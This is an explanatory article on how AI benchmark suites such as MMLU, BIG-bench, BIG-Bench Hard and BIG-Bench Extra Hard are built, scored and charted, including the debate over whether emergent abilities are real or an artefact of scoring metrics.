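# Tracking AI progress across domains with BIG-bench and other benchmark suites

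## How benchmark scores become a chart of AI progress

Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark suite is a group of benchmarks that researchers run and report together. BIG-bench, a suite of more than 200 text tasks, is one of the best known. Other tests cover images, video, music, games, computer programming and driving. Charts of benchmark scores over time are the most common evidence for how fast AI is improving, and they fill much of the technical chapter in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). No suite covers every domain, so tracking progress across domains always requires results from several suites.

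### What goes into a benchmark

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test usually called MMLU. Its tasks are multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected 15,908 questions from free online sources such as practice exams, and 14,079 of these form the test itself. Each question has four options and one right answer. The metric, the rule that turns answers into a number, is accuracy: the share of questions the system gets right.

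Two reference points give that number meaning. The first is the chance level, the score that random guessing would get, which is 25% with four options. The three smaller versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored between 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU, which is about chance level. The second is the human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues point out in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) that the scale for a balanced test with two possible answers effectively starts at 50%, and that wrong labels in the answer key can keep even a perfect system from reaching 100%.

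A score also depends on how the tester words the prompt (the text that the model receives), so a rise on a chart can come from better prompting. A zero-shot prompt contains only a one-line instruction and the question, while a few-shot prompt adds a few solved examples before the question. Hendrycks and colleagues used up to five examples, ended each prompt with "Answer:", and took whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most probable. The largest GPT-3 scored about 37.7% zero-shot and 43.9% few-shot, a gain of about six points with no change to the model. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out intermediate steps before answering. Stanford HAI notes that this works much better than asking for the answer directly on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question.

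### From scores to a line

To make the chart, someone gathers the scores of many systems, dates each one, and keeps only those that beat every earlier score. Suppose one system scores 60% in January, another 55% in June and a third 72% in December. The line stays at 60% until December, then rises to 72%, and the June score doesn't appear. This running maximum is the frontier. Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* shows the frontier, with a new point only where a system set a record. A paper can have more than one date because researchers revise their work. Under the rules of *AI metrics*, a copy of the data repository from an early tracking project, contributors use the date of a paper's first version if the result has not changed since.

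A line of this kind cannot fall, and its flat stretches are hard to interpret. Ott and colleagues list three possible causes of a plateau: the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest in the test, or scores have reached the test's ceiling. They sorted 1,079 score histories from language and vision tests by shape. Of these, 460 grew steadily, 378 rose early and then plateaued, and 241 stayed flat for a long period before jumping suddenly. A plateau is therefore weak evidence that progress has ended. Many tests also have too few results to plot a line. Of the 3,765 benchmarks in the collection, only 51% had results from three or more dates.

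The third cause of a plateau has a name, saturation: the best systems score so close to the ceiling that the test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this into a calculation. They take the top five models on a test and compare the gap between first and fifth place with the statistical noise in that gap,

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}$$

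where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the two scores and $n_{\text{eff}}$ stands for the number of questions. If $R$ is below 1.96, they treat the models as indistinguishable. An index, $\exp(-R^2)$, then runs from 0 (the models are well separated) to 1 (they are tied). Akhtar and colleagues reserve the word saturation for ties near the ceiling, and call a tie at a low score stagnation, since a new kind of model may break it. Reaching human level is a separate matter again: models can all beat people and still differ clearly from one another.

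The index depends heavily on the choice of $n_{\text{eff}}$. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so that a few very large tests do not dominate the comparison. For a test the size of MMLU, with first place at 90% and fifth at 88%, this gives an $R$ of about 0.5 and an index of 0.78, which they class as high saturation. With the full count of 14,079 questions, $R$ is above 5 and the index is practically zero. When they tried both settings on their 60 benchmarks, the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92). Only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same class, though most changes were to a neighbouring one, so the ranking is more reliable than the class of any single benchmark.

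### Putting people on the scale

A score of 70% on one test and 70% on another have little in common if guessing gives 25% on the first and nothing on the second. The usual remedy is to measure how much of the distance from a starting point to human performance a system has covered:

$$\text{human-relative score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{start}}{\text{human} - \text{start}}$$

If guessing scores 25%, people score 90% and the model scores 70%, the model has covered 45 of the 65 points, or 69%. On this scale, 0% matches guessing and 100% matches people. The formula also works for error rates, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

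Chart-makers do not agree on the starting point, however. The AI Index, the Stanford survey, gives the best model of each year as a percentage of the human baseline, which on a plain reading subtracts nothing for chance. Douwe Kiela and colleagues, whose chart is probably the most widely copied of its kind, set out their rule in *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), a post on the blog of the company Contextual AI. Their start is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark, and they plot it at −1, with human performance at 0. That is the formula above minus one. The same imaginary model comes out differently each time, here with 50% as the best early result:

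| Rule | Start | People | Model at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the human score (Stanford HAI) | 0% | 90% | 78% |
| Distance covered from chance | 25% | 90% | 69% |
| Distance covered from the first published result (Contextual AI) | 50% | 90% | 50%, plotted as −0.5 |

Under the first rule, a random guesser scores 28% of human level. Under the third, the starting point depends on how good AI was when the test came out, so tests from 1998 and 2022 begin at the same height on the chart even though the AI systems of those years were very different. Slopes on such a chart show how quickly researchers closed a gap, but little about how wide it was.

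The choice of human baseline matters even more. Hendrycks and colleagues give two for MMLU. Crowd workers without special training, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5%, and they estimate that experts would score 89.8%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which is 18.9 points above chance. The expert estimate is 64.8 points above chance and the crowd workers' score is 9.5 points above it, so GPT-3's margin over chance is 29% of the experts' and 199% of the crowd workers'.

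Neither figure describes a typical person very well. The expert figure combines the 95th percentile of real test-takers, for exams that had such data, with what the authors call an educated guess for the rest. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the baseline is the average score of specialists, which is only about 70%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets the human score at 100% for household chores and office tasks because people routinely do them. A single line marked "human" on a chart can therefore combine a measured average, an estimate for top candidates and an assumption.

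Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose replacing all of these with a scale based on the world's population. A question's level is $-\log_B(p)$, where $p$ is the share of people worldwide who would answer it correctly. With $B = 10$, one person in ten would answer a level 1 question correctly, and one in a hundred would answer a level 2 question correctly. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so they ask a language model to extrapolate from the groups who took existing tests, such as the international school assessment PISA. They could check extrapolations from subgroups of test-takers to full samples, but not from test-takers to humanity, which is a good reason to regard the scale as a proposal for now.

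### Who keeps the charts

Before 2017, different fields had separate records of AI progress. The Swedish Computer Chess Association followed chess programs, Rodrigo Benenson collected results in machine vision, and Gabriel Synnaeve did the same for speech recognition. That year the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, merged these and other collections in its AI Progress Measurement project. EFF wanted to know which kinds of AI would soon need legal and political attention, and found no good single source for the state of the art. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) arranged the data in three layers: problems such as image recognition, the metrics for each problem, and dated measurements on each metric. The collection covered games, vision, written and spoken language, and music. It has not been updated since 2017.

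Papers with Code, which Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started in 2018, did the same job on a much larger scale. The site linked research papers to their software and to leaderboards, tables that rank systems on a test. By February 2019 it listed more than 950 tasks and 500 leaderboards, according to Synced's *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (2019). It joined Facebook's AI research group in December 2019. Ott and colleagues drew their data from it, and Kiela and colleagues used it to find scores, as did Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues (2023) for *ImageNet*, a chart of image-labelling systems. Meta, formerly Facebook, later shut the site down. CodeSOTA, a site that offers itself as a replacement, dates the closure to 24–25 July 2025. The old data remain public. In May 2026 an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face revived the name on a new site, which held about 3,000 results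 a week after launch, according to his *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026).

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) first used Kiela's chart in *Dynabench* to argue against ordinary benchmarks. It showed that AI systems now reached human-level scores within a few years on tests, where they had once taken decades. On the same page, they warned that models with superhuman scores, by "the narrow criteria used to define human performance", still failed on simple examples. The 2023 version added newer language tests, including BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-bench. Our World in Data brought the chart to a wider public in *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, which changes each test's starting score to −100 and replaces the names of the 12 tests with names of abilities. BIG-Bench Hard becomes "complex reasoning", and HellaSwag,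 in which a system picks the likeliest continuation of a short scene, becomes "predictive reasoning". The new labels are easier for newcomers to understand, but they imply more than a test score can show. The data stop in 2023, so the chart is now a historical record.

The AI Index has lasted longest. It grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence and first appeared in November 2017, with EFF among the data suppliers listed by Stanford News (2017). The ninth edition, published in April 2026, has nine chapters on subjects ranging from research and the economy to medicine and public opinion. Its chart of human-relative scores follows 11 tests from 2012 to 2025, from image classification to agents that operate a computer. The editors collect scores from leaderboards and companies' announcements. They assume that the companies report accurately, although they also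 mention models that did worse when outsiders tested them. In the report, performance on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rises from about 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a year. These percentages are not raw scores; the raw score listed for GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, is about 76.3%.

All these charts combine results from separate tests taken by different systems. The lines for vision and driving may describe different systems, and even a single line may switch systems at every point. A system that reads handwritten digits and another that transcribes telephone calls could both reach human level without either being able to do the other's task. Eckersley and Nasser recognized this difficulty in 2017 and included solving all the solved problems "with a single system" in their list of unsolved ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which reprints Kiela's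 early lines beside newer ones, cautions that some of the older results came from models that were not general-purpose.

General-purpose models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. In the 2026 AI Index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on MMLU-Pro with 91.2%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 leads a test of calling external software tools with 77.5%, and two models from the JT series, JT-VL-Chat and JT3.5, share first place on the video test MVBench with 74.1%. A chart of the top score on each test would show a combination of scores that no single model had achieved. The same report covers driving mainly by counting trips, about 450,000 a week for the robotaxi company Waymo. A trip count has no chance level or human baseline, so it cannot be converted into a human-relative score.

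## BIG-bench: how it was built and what it found

BIG-bench stands for the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, a name that Synced (2022) traces to the imitation game Alan Turing described in 1950. The paper introducing it appeared in June 2022, with 204 tasks from about 450 authors at 132 institutions. They wanted to measure what language models could do and extrapolate what later models might do, so they looked for tasks that models of the time could not solve. They chose tasks by ten criteria, according to *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. For instance, a task had to make sense to people, and "memorizing the internet" should not be enough to solve it. The tasks came from the research community, and Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) caution in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* that the mix may not match what people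 ask of language models in practice.

### What the tasks look like

Most tasks are files with questions, expected answers and a scoring rule. The rest are short programs that can exchange several messages with the model, which suits games such as twenty questions. *BIG-bench*, a guide from AIOZ Network, which hosts a copy of the data, lists 167 tasks in file form. The files also include a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that helps developers find the questions and remove them from training data.

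Every task reaches the model as text, including chess. In the task "checkmate in one", the model receives the moves of a game in standard notation and has to name the move that gives checkmate. It gets no picture of the board, so it has to work out where every piece stands from the list of moves. *How to use the chess library* (2025) reproduces one item, which runs to 31 moves and ends "30. Kg4 Rxg2+ 31. Kf5". The right answer is the rook move Rg5#.

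Other tasks are much shorter. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the Boolean expressions task: "not ( ( not not True ) ) is", with the answer "False". In another task, the model must name a film from a row of emojis.

BIG-bench has no image, sound or driving tasks. A few tasks convert pictures into characters, such as one with handwritten digits drawn in keyboard symbols, but models of the time did badly on this kind of problem. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) found in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that on 8 of the 13 tasks tagged "visual reasoning", no model did better than guessing.

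Running the whole suite is expensive, so the organisers also released BIG-bench Lite, a subset of 24 tasks. Ye and colleagues count 42 because they count subtasks separately. They found no published account of how the organisers chose the tasks.

### Human raters and the normalised score

The organisers also gave the tasks to a team of human raters, who could search the internet while they worked. The organisers reported the average rater's score and the best rater's score as separate human baselines, and the two can be far apart. On multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* gives about 61% for the average rater and 100% for the best. The best model scored about 76%, between the two baselines, and guessing would score 25%. No model beat the best rater on any task. Since the raters could search for answers, an average of 61% suggests that the lower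 baseline depends on their effort as well as their knowledge.

To average tasks with different metrics, BIG-bench uses a normalised score, which applies the human-relative formula from the previous section with different end points. For each task, the authors set a low score, usually chance, as 0 and a high score, representing very good performance, as 100. If 25% counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100 on the mythology questions, the best model gets 68 and the average rater 48. A model that does worse than guessing gets a negative score.

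Google tested its PaLM model on BIG-bench before the suite's own paper came out. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, compared it with two earlier models, Gopher and Chinchilla, on the 58 tasks for which all three had results. With five solved examples in the prompt, PaLM's average score was higher than the average human rater's. This was a milestone in April 2022, but a model can have a higher average and still score lower on many individual tasks. Researchers later grouped 23 tasks on which the best reported model still scored below the average human rater as BIG-bench Hard.

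### Steady gains and sudden jumps

Larger models generally did better. The organisers tested OpenAI's GPT-3, PaLM, and a Google family called BIG-G, each in several sizes. On multiple-choice tasks with three solved examples, BIG-G's average accuracy rose from nearly 33% with a few million parameters to around 42% with more than a hundred billion, a more than ten-thousandfold increase in size. Narang and Chowdhery describe PaLM's average on the 58 tasks as log-linear, meaning that multiplying the model's size by a fixed factor adds roughly the same number of points each time.

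Individual tasks behaved quite differently from the average, and the BIG-bench authors defined two measures to describe them. Linearity is "the extent to which performance improves reliably with scale", as Ye and colleagues quote it. Breakthroughness is the extent to which a model learns a task only after it passes a critical size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, reproduce the BIG-bench authors' formula for detecting jumps, under the name "emergence score". For scores $y_1, y_2, \dots$ from the smallest model to the largest, it is

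$$\frac{\pm\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\text{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

with a plus sign if the best score came from a larger model than the worst score did. The numerator is the total change and the denominator is the size of a typical step. Suppose six models score 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The total change is 50 and the typical step is 10, so the result is 5. If they score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 instead, the typical step is 1 and the result is 50.

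However, the formula can give a high value when scores barely change. Scores of 25.0, 25.1, 25.0, 25.1, 25.0 and 27.0 give a result of 20, four times that of the steady climb from 0 to 50, even though the two-point gain could be luck. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore treat a high value only as a hint and also use labels that people assigned by hand.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei and colleagues introduced the term still used for these sudden jumps. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance. One of their examples is a BIG-bench arithmetic task with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13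 billion parameters, as did Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

Two of the authors then sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by the shape of their curves. Counting the entries in their published lists gives these totals:

| Shape of the curve | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise with model size | 58 | Date understanding, unit conversion |
| Near chance, then a clear rise | 67 | Hindu mythology, films from emojis |
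| Near chance for every model | 45 | Checkmate in one, Python programming |
| Other, including noisy results | 40 | Boolean expressions |

Of the 67 emergent tasks, 25 emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. The two authors sorted the tasks using their own judgement of what counts as near chance. They found no clear trend in which kinds of task were emergent. Some of the earliest examples of emergence came from arithmetic, but a relatively low share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent.

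The critical size for a task can also differ between model families. On 14 tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion were near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion did better than chance. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. A jump on a chart of model size therefore shows the size at which one family succeeded, and another family may need far fewer parameters.

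The dispute matters for forecasting because, if abilities really arrive without warning, it is hard to predict from tests on today's models what the next ones will do. Schaeffer and colleagues mention the worry that this could include dangerous capabilities, but they attribute many of the jumps to the scoring rule.

If a model computes a sum with a five-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability $p$, it gets all five right with probability $p^5$. An all-or-nothing metric gives credit only in that case. A metric with partial credit could instead count the wrong digits, whose expected number is $5(1-p)$.

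| Chance that one digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The model improves by ten points in each row. Each step reduces the number of wrong digits by half a digit, but the all-or-nothing score rises by 5 points in the first step and 41 in the last. A chart of the all-or-nothing score would make it look as if the model could barely add at first and then suddenly learned how.

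Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to model size through cross-entropy loss, a penalty that shrinks as the model gives more probability to the right text. Researchers have found that this loss falls smoothly as models grow, following a power law. If a model with $N$ parameters has a loss of $(N/c)^\alpha$ per token (a word or piece of a word), where $c$ is positive and $\alpha$ negative, its chance of getting a token right is $\exp(-(N/c)^\alpha)$. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the chance of a perfect answer is

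$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx \left[\exp\!\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)\right]^{L}$$

They admit that real errors are not independent, but the curve has the same general shape as the published jumps.

Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 30% of the time, it gets the whole answer right about once in 400 attempts. On a test with 100 questions it will most likely score zero, and readers of the chart will conclude that it cannot add. Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. The four GPT-3 models that the team could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so any change between the last two sizes appears as one step.

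The team tested the idea on these four models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump. They then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one, and the improvement became smooth. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on the all-or-nothing metric.

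For BIG-bench, they mostly had to rely on published scores. Over 92% of the hand-labelled emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics: exact match, which requires the whole answer to be right, and multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most BIG-bench tasks may well use those two metrics anyway. LaMDA's outputs were public, which allowed a better test. The jumps that LaMDA seemed to show on some multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to what was true.

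The researchers also created apparent jumps on purpose. Small image networks got steadily better at reconstructing pictures as they grew. But when the researchers counted only the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the skill all at once.

### The replies

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They found that on six emergent tasks, LaMDA's cross-entropy loss was already improving at model sizes where its ordinary scores were near chance. They also used metrics that give partial credit to rescore three tasks that require written answers. The jumps remained, so they concluded that all-or-nothing scoring could not fully explain them. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, which compare an answer's wording with a reference text, can also change abruptly. In simulations, a small change in the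 error rate changed both scores by a large amount.

Multiple-choice questions are harder to explain with the five-digit example, since the model only has to pick one letter. On three tasks, Wei and colleagues found that as models grew, the loss fell for right and wrong answers together, and accuracy rose substantially only at the size where the two losses separated. A model can thus improve at predicting the general form of an answer long before it improves at choosing between the options.

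Du and colleagues produced the most direct counter-evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They plotted performance on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval, against pre-training loss (a model's average error in predicting text) rather than model size. They measured performance with accuracy and two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. On all three, performance began to improve once the loss fell below the same threshold. They therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

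The Brier score removed the jumps in one study but not in another, which used different models and tests. The choice of metric explains jumps well on tasks that require long exact answers, such as sums, but its role in multiple-choice tests is less settled. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against reading their paper as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that the "mirage" argument is strongest if the word means unpredictable, because a smoother metric makes the behaviour easier to predict. Du and colleagues' definition does not mention predictability.

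The argument has continued. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing metrics but reports discontinuous changes in internal measurements of small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

However the dispute ends, a flat line on an all-or-nothing test can hide steady improvement, and a jump is poor evidence that models changed suddenly. All-or-nothing scoring may explain some of the 241 score histories that Ott and colleagues found to be flat and then suddenly rising. But users often care about the all-or-nothing score, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong.

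### How much of the score table is predictable

Ye and colleagues tested how well a program could predict a missing BIG-bench result from the others the organisers had published. Each record combines a score with the model family, the number of parameters, the task, and the number of solved examples in the prompt. After filtering, they had 56,143 records covering 134 tasks, divided into 313 subtasks, and 51 models from six families.

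The researchers first held out a random part of the records and trained several kinds of predictor on the rest. The best ones, a small neural network and a method based on decision trees, missed the true score by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and explained over 95% of the variance in scores. This setting is fairly easy, because a model's score with two solved examples is not hard to guess from its scores with one and three.

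In the hardest setting, the team chose some model families and some tasks and hid all of those families' scores on those tasks. For example, the predictor was given GPT-3's scores on other tasks and other families' scores on the chosen tasks, but not GPT-3's scores on the chosen tasks. The share of variance explained fell to 86%, which is still high, so much of a new model's profile can be predicted from a limited number of test results.

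In the random setting, emergent tasks were only slightly harder to predict than the rest, with 94% of the variance explained against 95%. Modified arithmetic, which Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent, was one of the most predictable tasks. According to Ye and colleagues, this is probably because the predictor had been trained on results showing the same jump in other model families or with other numbers of examples. It sometimes extended known jumps to new cases wrongly, and in the harder settings it predicted several that never happened. These findings are of little help in predicting the first model to make a jump, because the study mainly concerns gaps within the range of existing results, and even there larger models were harder to predict.

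If scores are this predictable, running every task on every new model is partly wasted effort. The team therefore looked for a small set of subtasks that best predicted a new model family's scores on all the others. They drew 5,000 random sets and kept the best. A set of eight predicted the other scores as well as BIG-bench Hard, which has 24 subtasks by their count, and even randomly chosen sets of 16 matched it. BIG-bench Hard's designers chose its tasks for difficulty and did not intend them to represent the full suite, and using it as a summary can mislead. Scores predicted from BIG-bench Hard put a two-billion-parameter BIG-G model ahead of a GPT-3 model that was better on the full suite.

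The best small sets contained varied tasks. When the team grouped similar subtasks and took one from the middle of each group, the resulting set was about as good as the best of the 5,000 random draws, or better. However, they had only six model families, which they say makes the search for a small set unstable. Their data also predate models that write out long reasoning before they answer, so the eight subtasks that best summarised the models of 2022 may summarise current ones poorly.

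## The harder language tests that replaced BIG-bench

Newer models soon solved many of BIG-bench's tasks, and developers turned to BIG-bench Hard, released in October 2022. It contains the 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater. By early 2025, leading models were scoring above 90% on it, and a replacement called BIG-Bench Extra Hard came out. Exam-style tests such as MMLU went through a similar cycle.

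### BIG-bench Hard

The researchers who built BIG-bench Hard also limited it to tasks with more than 100 questions and a simple metric, either exact match or multiple choice, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). They randomly sampled up to 250 questions from each task, for a total of 6,511.

The models that failed these tasks had answered directly, without writing out their reasoning. When the researchers added chain-of-thought prompting, Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, beat the average rater on 17 of the 23 tasks. Much of the models' apparent weakness therefore came from the way they were prompted. Scores kept rising, and Codesota's *BIG-Bench Hard* puts the leading models above 90% by 2024–2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, ranks first among the 21 models in LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Hard*, with 93.1%. It probably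 still leads because companies stopped publishing scores on the test.

The Google DeepMind team that designed BIG-Bench Extra Hard found several weaknesses in the old tasks, including a high chance level, since eight of the 23 tasks have only two options. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models, corrects for guessing with a normalised score like BIG-bench's, so 75% on a two-option task counts as 50. Small models look much less capable on this scale. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 gets about 20 with 1.5 billion parameters and about 35 with 7 billion, according to *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026).

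Another weakness was that models could use shortcuts. In the geometric shapes task, the model reads the commands for a line drawing and names the shape. The command M puts the pen down at a point, and each L draws a straight line to the next point. A model can learn that three L commands mean a triangle without working out where the lines go. Splitting one side of the triangle into two shorter lines would make this rule fail without changing the shape.

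The questions were also short, and most needed only a few steps of reasoning. The Boolean expression quoted in the previous section fits on one line, and a person can solve it in seconds. A high score on such items is weak evidence that a model can keep track of many facts over several pages.

### How the designers made BIG-Bench Extra Hard

The designers replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. The new tasks include following long chains of deduction, keeping track of objects and times over long texts, and learning new rules from examples, as *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) describes. Each task has 200 questions, except the one on what ambiguous pronouns refer to, which has 120, for a total of 4,520.

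The designers tested each new version of a task on two reference models, a general-purpose one and a reasoning model (a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers). If either scored 70% or more, they made the task harder and tested it again.

They summarised the results with a harmonic mean, which penalises uneven performance. For $n$ tasks with scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$, it is

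$$H = \frac{n}{\dfrac{1}{a_1} + \dots + \dfrac{1}{a_n}}$$

A model with 90% on one task and 10% on another has a plain average of 50%, but its harmonic mean is $2/(1/90 + 1/10) = 18\%$. A model with 50% on both tasks gets 50% by either measure. Because a score of zero would mean dividing by zero, the designers first add one percentage point to every task score.

The two averages gave very different pictures of the same launch results in February 2025:

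| Best model of each kind | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose (Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 23.9% | 9.8% |
| Reasoning (OpenAI's o3-mini) | 54.2% | 44.8% |

The harmonic mean suits a test of general reasoning because a model cannot make up for a skill it lacks by excelling at another. However, it gives far more weight to the worst task than to the others. If a model scores 50% on 22 tasks and zero on the last, its plain average is 48% and its adjusted harmonic mean is about 16%. If it then reaches 10% on the last task, the harmonic mean jumps to about 44%, while the plain average rises by less than half a point. A chart of harmonic means could therefore show what looks like a sudden leap in reasoning when a model has only stopped scoring zero on one task.

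Failures of format can matter as much as failures of reasoning. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* reran the test on five openly available models and recorded how often the scoring program could not find a final answer in the output. Three of the models had almost the same plain average:

| Model | Plain average | Harmonic mean | No answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
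| Skywork-OR1 32B | 20.2% | 5.3% | 49.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.1% | 4.0% | 58.3% |

Llama was right on about 21% of the questions for which the program found an answer, and GPT-OSS on about 46%. The second figure may overstate GPT-OSS's accuracy, since a model is more likely to finish an easy question than a hard one. Even so, the two models lost most of their points in different ways, which their average scores don't show.

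Low scores may not reflect any reasoning. *ReSyn* (2026) compared models of about 7 billion parameters with a rule that always gives each task's most common correct answer. An ordinary model scored about 11%, lower than the rule. After extra training on computer-generated reasoning problems, it scored 14.3% and beat the rule on seven of the 23 tasks, up from three.

### Scores since the launch

Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model that Google released for anyone to download, has the highest published score of 2026. Google's model description on Hugging Face lists it at 74.4%. The smaller versions scored 64.8%, 53.0%, 33.1% and 21.9%, in descending order of size. Even the smallest beat Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model from the year before, which scored 19.3% without written-out reasoning.

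Google used the plain average, since its 19.3% for Gemma 3 matches the model's plain average in the launch results, where its harmonic mean was only 4.9%. The 74.4% should therefore be compared with the plain average of 54.2%, a gain of about 20 points in just over a year. LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* gives the test's harmonic-mean range as 9.8% to 44.8% and ranks Gemma 4 first with 0.744. Subtracting 44.8% from 74.4% gives a gain of about 30 points, but about a third of that comes from switching averages.

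LLM Stats lists results for only nine models, so 74.4% is probably well below what the strongest models of late 2026 could reach. On Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test described below, Google reports just 19.5% for Gemma 4 31B without tools. The best reported score on BIG-Bench Extra Hard has not risen mainly because developers do not publish their results on it.

### Does hardening a test penalise particular models?

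Both reference models came from Google's Gemini family, and the finished test may put them at a disadvantage. Two equally good models might each answer 60% of a set of draft questions correctly, with unrelated mistakes. If a designer keeps only the questions that the first model fails, the first model scores 0% and the second still scores 60%. If the two models always make the same mistakes, both score 0%. Real models fall between these two cases, so a model used for filtering scores lower than an equally able model that the designer never tried.

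The procedure for BIG-Bench Extra Hard was gentler than this. The designers changed whole tasks, such as by requiring more steps, and accepted scores of up to 70% from the two reference models. A longer chain of deduction is harder for every model, whereas a question kept because one model got it wrong may be one that model missed by chance. The launch results do not suggest a large penalty for the Gemini family either, since a Gemini model led the general-purpose group. However, that model was not one of the two references, and an OpenAI model led the reasoning group by a wide margin. The launch table alone cannot separate a small bias from a real difference in ability.

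Designers who adjust a test until current models do badly also distort charts of progress. Part of the low score reflects quirks of those models, so newer models with different quirks gain some points without reasoning any better. This makes the first part of the curve too steep, especially when designers filter individual questions.

### The exam-style tests

BIG-Bench Extra Hard mostly tests reasoning over information in the prompt. A parallel series of tests relies more on what a model already knows. The series began in 2018 with GLUE, a suite of nine language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models passed its human baseline of 87.1 in about a year. SuperGLUE replaced it in 2019 with harder tasks. In January 2021, a Microsoft model scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, passing the human baseline of 89.8.

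MMLU and its successors moved from sentences to school, university and professional exams:

| Test | Launch | Best score at launch | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | Above the human baseline in mid-2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | about 71 | Above the human baseline in January 2021 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | Above 90% by 2024 |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | Its Diamond subset saturated by September 2026 |
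| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10% | Revised as HLE-Diamond, best score 68% in October 2026 |

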